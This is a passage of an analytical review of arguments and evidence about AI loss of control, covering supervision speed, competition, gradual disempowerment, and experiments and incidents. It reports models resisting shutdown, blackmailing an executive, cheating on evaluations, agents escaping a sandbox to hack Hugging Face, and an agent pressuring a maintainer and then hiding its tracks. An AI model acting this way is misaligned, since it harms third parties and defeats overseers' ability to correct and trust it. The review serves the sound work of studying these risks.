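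Belrose and Pope are therefore most convincing about goals that hurt performance during training. Training puts only weak pressure on a network to remove a goal that produces the intended behaviour on every training example, because such a goal barely hurts performance. They are also right that developers can often fix a problem once they notice it, as OpenAI's researchers did with the models that had learned to give malicious answers.

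*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) accepts that resources are useful but denies that every system would pursue them without limit. Suppose that a paperclip-making AI could gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in accumulating it. The specialist would use everything it gained to gain more, leaving nothing for making paperclips. A paperclip AI clever enough to foresee this would face the same control problem as people do, and would leave the specialist switched off. The argument fails if the paperclip AI can gain power by itself, or if it can build a specialist that reliably shares its goal, which would require solving an alignment problem that people haven't solved.

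Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that the system could succeed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of several thousand years ago, mostly because of technology and institutions rather than better brains. A highly intelligent system with no money, legal standing or access to equipment might therefore achieve little. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep such a system's power limited through ordinary safeguards such as audits and restricted access.

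*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) expects that a misaligned system would have a reason to disempower people, because many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum and people would use theirs to disable or correct the system. The paper considers deploying power-seeking AGI an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify how it would gain power. This is a sensible reason for caution, but as a forecast it assumes that being very good at reaching goals is enough to gain power, which is the point in dispute. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the question of whether AI systems would gain power from the question of whether people would lose theirs as a result. He counts money as a form of power, and in a growing economy AI systems and people could both have more of it.

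Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong if a highly intelligent system is isolated and has to start with nothing, but weaker if people give the system accounts, budgets and control of machinery because it does good work.

### A chief executive at one fiftieth of the speed

*Control Inversion* argues that supervision would fail even if the system were willing to obey. It gives the example of a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her rapidly growing company. Her eight-hour day spans 400 company hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. By the time she has spent an hour on a report, her staff have had more than a working week to move on from what it describes. Anyone who asks her a question that takes ten minutes to answer waits a full working day. Another 800 company hours pass in the 16 hours before she returns the next morning.

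Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how the employees mean well but can't wait for her, so they find bureaucratic ways to "route around" her and move as much decision-making as possible to people who work at their own speed. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this quite persuasive. Work to do and a bottleneck at the top are enough to make the employees route around her, even if the company has no goal that conflicts with hers.

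Suppose the company has one important decision to make every company hour and she needs six minutes to review each. She receives 400 a day and has time for 80, or 20%. If she picks them at random, she has an 80% chance of missing a single bad decision. But if the staff make the same kind of mistake ten times, she has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated mistakes than at stopping a single decision that nobody can undo. They also work only if she can recognise a mistake when she sees it.

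Real AI systems may well differ from people this much in speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, an eight-hour day would span 80 to 800 company hours. Amodei adds that the physical world and other software may slow such systems down. Concrete takes weeks to cure no matter how fast the architect works, so a slow supervisor has more time to intervene in building a bridge than in trading shares.

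Company boards already work at something like the slow chief executive's pace. A board that meets for six days a year, at a firm that works 250, is present for about one day in 42. Boards keep some control anyway, because they choose the managers, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss people. They also rely on auditors who work as fast as the accountants whose books they check. Even so, boards sometimes learn about a fraud only when the company has collapsed. The slow chief executive could have fast assistants too, including AI ones, but she would need grounds to trust them, and that may or may not be easier than the problem she started with.

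### When the supervisor lacks the concepts

More time would not help a supervisor who can't understand the choices. Conitzer's *Ant aligned humans* puts humans in the AI's position, serving ants. The humans are aligned if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what a human might think best for them. In one scenario, a disease spreads that the humans could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world. Ants with no concept of a microbe couldn't have asked for that research.

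If the humans do only what the ants understand, they must leave the disease untreated. They could instead act on knowledge the ants lack, which might make the ants healthier, but the ants would have no way to tell medicine from an attack. Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts and ask for explanations, but whether they could follow a superintelligence's explanation is unknown.

Everyday software shows that greater skill alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable. A driver can follow a navigation program that covers far more roads than she knows, and turn it off when she arrives. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and nobody has trouble controlling it. But in both cases the person chooses the goal, the program has almost no authority, and a mistake usually shows up before it does much harm. None of these conditions would hold for an agent that runs a company's finances for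 a year unless someone designed its job to include them.

### Pressure to delegate

An operator could keep all the safeguards and accept slower work. Competition makes this costly. Consider two firms that must each decide whether a person will approve their agents' important decisions. The numbers are invented profits, with firm A's first:

| | B keeps human approval | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
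| **A drops it** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by dropping human approval, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 8 each, when they would have earned 10 each by keeping it. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or misled. But if a law made any firm without human approval pay 5 for the harm it causes, dropping approval would earn A 9 instead of 14 if B kept it, and 3 instead of 8 if B dropped it. A would then earn more by keeping approval in both cases. The pressure to delegate comes from the rules of the market as well as from the technology, and governments can change those rules.

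AI developers say they are under such pressure themselves. In a joint statement that Clark reproduces, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence warn that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition makes it very hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. The statement is about the speed of development, but a company that lets AI do its research because its rivals do is responding to the same competition.

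*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition will also shape the agents. Companies and governments will adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and these will tend to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Some will become so embedded in power grids or financial systems that people can hardly deactivate them. This argument depends on these traits winning customers. Dog breeders also applied strong selection, and mostly got obedient animals because owners wanted obedience. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. This is plausible for errors that quickly cost the company money, but companies have a much worse record with harm that falls on other people or takes decades to appear.

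In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes remains pessimistic even assuming that controllable AI has an easy technical solution, because of competition and coordination problems. Belrose and Pope argue that developers can shape an AI as they like, but their argument doesn't show what competitors will ask their AI to do or how closely they will watch it.

### Gradual disempowerment

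Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. First, people influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human work and thought, so they benefit from keeping people healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody demands it. If AI replaced most human work, this dependence would disappear and people's deliberate influence would weaken.

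A government, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, and AI did the work of officials and soldiers, a strike or a tax revolt would no longer threaten it. Citizens could still vote, but those who control the AI would have less to fear from ignoring the result. People's loss of influence over the economy could also spread to politics and culture, since wealthy companies can influence laws and shape what people believe.

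Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even though they may be richer than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. In an interview, David Duvenaud, a co-author, compares relative disempowerment to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned all the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Kings similarly lost power while keeping their thrones. Many aristocrats and kings continued to live very comfortably, so neither comparison is an example of absolute disempowerment.

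*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the point about culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A culture that made its members unable to work or feed themselves used to die out, but it could survive and spread if machines did the work.

It is plausible but uncertain that a system that needs people less will serve them less. Governments with large oil revenues offer a partial test because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists have often found that such governments are less democratic, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, stayed one. Pensioners do little paid work but are politically powerful in many countries, though they live among relatives and younger voters who expect to grow old too. Institutions can keep serving people they don't need, at least for a while, but nobody has seen whether they would if they needed hardly anyone.

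*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism because Kulveit and colleagues' account, like similar ones, assumes that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because if millions of people lost their incomes, they would buy less and might vote for bans or sabotage data centres. Any of these could slow the progress that was displacing them. Such a backlash would have to come while people still had enough influence for it to work.

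Researchers also disagree about whether obedient AI would prevent the problem. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that present technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because even if they fully succeed, no one knows what to do next. Another replies that corrigible AI is relevant to this kind of problem. An obedient adviser might warn its user, "If you hand this over, you won't get it back." But the user may still hand it over if competitors are doing so, as either firm in the table would.

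Some people believe humanity should deliberately hand over control to AI, a view that has become known as "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei rejected the idea in late November 2026, but Williams doubts him because of his earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He considers every alternative worse, except not building superintelligence. Even a deliberate handover would meet the definition of loss of control if people could not reverse it.

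### What greater autonomy changes

Greater autonomy strengthens some of these premises and does not affect others. The two parts of autonomy, the ability to act without help and the authority to do so, also have different effects.

| Premise | Greater ability to act unaided | Greater authority |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues goals over long periods | Stronger, since long tasks require it to keep to a goal | Little change |
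| Its goals differ from what developers intended | No direct change | No direct change |
| Staying on and gaining resources help with most goals | No change | No change |
| It could succeed against people | Stronger | Much stronger |
| People can't follow its work | Stronger, since more happens between checks | Stronger, since fewer steps need approval |
| Competition pushes people to delegate | Stronger, since delegation pays better | Little change at first, then stronger as rivals follow |
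| Institutions that don't need people stop serving them | No change | No change, but institutions come to need people less |

Whether a system has the wrong goals depends mainly on its training. Giving a model a credit card doesn't change what it pursues, although a mistaken goal that was harmless in a chat window can do harm once the model can spend money. Training agents on week-long projects may indirectly make wrong goals more likely, because the results are harder to check and developers may therefore reward the wrong thing more often. A long time horizon is not evidence of bad goals, and it makes even the first premise only somewhat more likely, since a system can keep to an assigned goal for a week without having any of its own.

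The premises that become stronger when an agent is given more authority are also the easiest for an operator to weaken, by withdrawing permissions or restoring an approval step. This is quick when the agent is new and the staff still know how to do its job, but it could be very hard for an organisation that has let its trained staff go, as the benefits office did.

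## What experiments and incidents show so far

Operators may one day need to take permissions back from an agent that resists. The likelihood of this depends on how agents behave, which researchers have been testing for several years. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of how good those tests are. They chose 19 studies of eight properties, such as deception and self-preservation, that writers on loss of control think would contribute to it. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property in question, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result holds outside the test. For example, a driving test in an empty car park has reasonable construct validity because the candidate does drive. It has poor content validity if it leaves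 out reversing, and poor external validity if the result doesn't show how well the candidate drives on a motorway.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" score made a study's result speculative. Otherwise, a study with mostly "proceed with caution" scores counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly "reasonable" scores counted as strong evidence. Some studies tested several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 assessments.

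| Property | Assessments | Rating | Range under stricter or more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and pursuing goals unaided | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
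| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting a badly specified reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
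| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, which could be weak whether the probability of loss of control is low or high. They also decline to turn the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control itself, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

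Uuk and colleagues' rating rules can hide differences between properties. Weak studies cannot produce a strong rating, however many agree, so deception, with seven assessments, gets the same rating as goal misgeneralisation, with one. That one assessment is based on Betley's experiment with insecure code, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that the experiment measured goal misgeneralisation. They also selected partly for how influential a study was, which probably favoured striking positive results.

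No study in the review scored better than "caution" for external validity. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a model actually escape. The models studied all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review covers none of the agents that caused the incidents of summer 2026. It also leaves out passive loss of control, so its ratings are relevant to the argument that a system would resist correction, but not to the argument that people couldn't keep up with an obedient one.

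### Tests of shutdown and disobedience

If staying in operation helps with most goals, a model with a task to finish should sometimes resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this in 2025. They gave models easy mathematics problems and access to a computer. Partway through, the model saw a message that the computer would shut down before it could finish. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and still interfered in seven when it did. The full study covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to. The highest rate of interference under any set of instructions was 97%.

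One explanation is that the instructions conflicted. The model was told to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible, but not which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and read the models' written reasoning, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed focused on finishing the task. When they stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. Clearer instructions also greatly reduced interference in Palisade's own tests, though a few models still interfered occasionally.

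Confusion about priorities doesn't explain all of Palisade's results. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight, so a model that was only confused about priorities should have obeyed more often when the instruction was there. Models also interfered with shutdown more often when the prompt encouraged them to think about their own survival. They may have valued survival, or they may have been playing a role familiar from science fiction.

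Even if the models' only goal was to finish their math problems, the result supports the premise that continued operation is an instrumental subgoal. But the experiment suggests that the incentive is weak in present models, since one clear sentence usually removed it.

Anthropic's Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested more serious disobedience in 2025. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

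These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The researchers adjusted the story until harmful action was practically the only way for the model to keep its position or its goal, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the situation as a puzzle with one solution. Some models argued that blackmail served the company's interests. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it thought the scenario was a test, so it is unclear whether the measured rates are too high or too low.

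In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a broader criticism, comparing research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim believed that he was forming sentences, until they studied the video and saw that he was largely copying his teachers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and describes behaviour in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume the conclusion.

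The criticism is strongest against single transcripts of a model apparently plotting. It is weaker against Palisade's controlled study, which changed one feature of the instructions at a time and measured the effect. An operator whose shutdown command fails has a problem whether the model wanted to survive, misread its orders or was acting out a story. But the cause matters for predicting whether the failure will recur, because clearer instructions would fix a misreading and might not change a persistent goal.

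### How often agents cheat

Much of the evidence that AI systems pursue something other than what their developers intended comes from cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, five models tried to find hidden strings of characters in simulated computer networks. The exercise involved hacking, but only within set limits. All five models tried to cheat without being told to. The Decoder reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers trained them. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

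Some of this cheating could come from misunderstanding the rules. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested that with 22 models, 23 security exercises and three sets of instructions, 1,518 runs in total. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Unclear rules therefore seem to explain much of the cheating but not all of it, since eight models still passed exercises by breaking a rule they had just read. Four models cheated more after a warning, though some of those increases may be chance because each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions.

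The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives results from both ends of the ranking. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

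| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and three models from one developer range from 8% to 63%. Cheating is clearly not a fixed consequence of building capable agents, which supports Belrose and Pope's view that developers have a lot of control over how their models behave. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 100 such tasks would have about a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating, if the runs were independent. The scenarios are also ordinary tasks, whereas agents have behaved worst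 when a task was nearly impossible.

A model that cheats has learned to value passing the test over doing the job, or at least to act as if it does. Such cheating confirms that training can produce unintended aims, but not that those aims last beyond the task or involve anything more than a score.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, cheating by AI agents affected systems outside the test they were taking. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had given them fewer safeguards than it uses for products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research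 infrastructure. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

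The agents were only trying to get a passing score. The exercise had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the days they spent breaking into another company's computers didn't improve their scores. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

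The incident is better evidence about long-term goals and instrumental subgoals than the laboratory experiments are, because nobody wrote a scenario to provoke it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that might help the others. Some stopped reasoning about their task and collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour. But the agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, so the swarm wasn't a unified mind with one plan. Their common purpose grew out of a test they had been unable to pass.

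Misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain the attack either. One agent described it as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then went back to looking for a solution. Another paused because it judged an action unauthorised, after which a third posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. It thinks this may have made the later behaviour more likely. This fits the premise about unintended goals, because the developers had been rewarding a habit they didn't want.

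Experiments published that November suggest why so many agents joined in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. The effect also carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

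Because Vaid changed only what the agents saw, the difference must come from the example. The experiment is much closer to the controlled research that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. But the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and some may have taken that as permission to cheat. Catching one cheating agent is evidently not enough if others have already seen what it did.

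### Disputes over what the incidents mean

*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes an incident that AISI reported in August from its own testing. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the exercise's scope, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

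In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a real open-source program, invented online identities and pressured one maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no sign that anyone was harmed. AISI called it the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

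Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind such events. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it had set up some of the prompts wrongly. Her explanation fits the agents' choice of methods well, since an agent doing someone's accounts would be less likely to write malicious code, but it fits their choice of targets less well. Some agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company that no one had asked them to attack.

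Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, is more worried because models from several developers have behaved similarly. He thinks laboratories have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't. Gray Swan's results four months later are partial evidence against his view, since OpenAI's newest models cheated in about 1% of ordinary tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the rate were similar on tasks as hard as the 198 that no model had solved.

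### Whether agents could stay out of control

All these agents failed because people stopped them. The premise that a system could succeed against human opposition has much less support than the premise about unintended goals. The best evidence on whether a system could succeed comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

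METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

One reason was that agents able to complete long software projects were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a similar result in 2025 with older models, which mostly failed tests of stealth. Uuk and colleagues count that study as weak evidence against strategic deception.

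METR also considered agents' motives. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on real incidents, the incentives that training creates and the absence of some behaviour it might have expected. This makes its conclusion less vulnerable to the objection that the models were role-playing, although companies supplied many of the incidents and may have missed others.

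The July incident fits METR's assessment fairly well. The agents were numerous and persistent but not stealthy, and OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on the day a security alert led it to investigate. Until then, however, the agents hadn't had to withstand an active investigation. One of them left the first note on the message board on 12 May, a week before METR published its report. One of OpenAI's teams saw activity on the board and forbidden internet use later that month, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't understand the significance of either. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. The alert came on 19 July, more than a week after the agents had begun using Hugging Face accounts that weren't theirs.

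That delay also supports the argument that people can't keep up with fast systems, which the tests of shutdown and deception don't address. The 70,000 messages were mostly from a single week, or about 10,000 a day. Someone who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through fewer than 3,000. METR's investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow its hacking exercise live and learned of the trouble from unusual network traffic. The incidents are evidence that supervision failed, but not that failure was unavoidable, because better tools and clearer responsibilities could have shortened both delays.

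### Combining motive and ability

Loss of control through resistance requires both bad goals and enough ability. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this combination. They used 29 sets of tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and tendency to escape notice. They multiplied the three scores, so a model with a near-zero score on any of them gets a low product. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often each model completed a harmful objective undetected.

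The total score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate, so it accounted for about 71% (0.84²) of the variation in that rate between models. Capability alone explained the results poorly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often. In the Qwen family of models, versions that reasoned at length before answering were more capable but also had worse motives.

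This is the most direct evidence that the premises vary separately and that a developer could lower the risk by working on any of them. But the correlation comes from only 13 models, and Huang and colleagues built the simulated cases from the same components as the score, so some agreement was expected. For single scenarios the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. It is not known whether the score would predict failures outside a simulation.

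None of these studies covers the strongest existing models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

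Employees' fears are weaker evidence than an experiment with a published design, because outsiders can't see which tests went badly or how often. But the employees have seen models that no outsider has publicly tested, and their account matches the forecast METR made in May. METR's work inside four companies that spring shows that outsiders could check such claims if the companies gave them access again.

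## Why present methods forecast the risk poorly

METR's forecast of May 2026 covered only the months ahead and concerned companies whose systems METR had inspected. People who write laws or plan research have to look further ahead with much less information.

A forecast that people will lose control of AI combines three others: when a capability will arrive, how a system with that capability will tend to behave, and whether people will keep control of it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to have an agent run its accounts from 2030. It needs to know whether agents will be able to do a year's accounts by then, whether such an agent would report its own mistakes, and whether the company's staff would notice unreported mistakes and could take the work back. The last question depends on the staff, the auditors and the company's rivals as well as on the agent. Good evidence on one question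 can be almost useless for the others. Agents may complete longer tasks every year without becoming any more or less honest, and a company with an honest agent can still end up with nobody who understands its accounts.

### Extending a trend

Researchers often forecast when a capability will arrive by measuring progress for a few years and extending the trend, as they do with time horizons. One forecast of this general kind, in METR's *Notes*, comes from Thomas Kwa's model, which has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will be doing 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

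Since November 2026 forecasters have also been able to extend the trend in pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures because he wants developers to share a measure of progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 1.39 for 25%, and zero for 100%. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over every word or word fragment in a large sample of text.

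OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from the company's own software, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a typical OpenAI model gave to the correct next fragment of code had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17%.

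Forecasting 2027 from this requires choosing which line to extend, and that depends on why the line bent. In *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model that appeared around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, the company was working through a backlog, and the steep fall should end once the backlog is cleared. But according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. In that case the loss could keep falling as fast or faster. Both explanations fit the same few points. gw doesn't claim to have proved the mundane one, only that any alternative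 has to explain the data better.

The size of the bend is uncertain too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its text sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments after GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for that. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and according to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

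Even a perfectly measured loss would be an unreliable guide to capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between them, had a time horizon about 60 times that of GPT-4. Developers made much of that progress with reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pre-training, but reinforcement learning doesn't affect the loss at all. A forecast made in 2023 by extending the loss curve would have missed most of the progress of the next two years.

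In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall steeply, but Techkoll reports that neither METR's nor Epoch AI's capability index changed trend at the same time. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could raise test scores even when loss barely changes. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three out of four measures of capability, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. A forecaster's answer to whether and when progress accelerated therefore depends on which measure they pick.

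Translating a point on any of these lines into a particular ability is harder still. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Progress also depends on how easily developers can check the results. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Even within coding, passing an automatic test is easier than doing useful work. In March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the tests.

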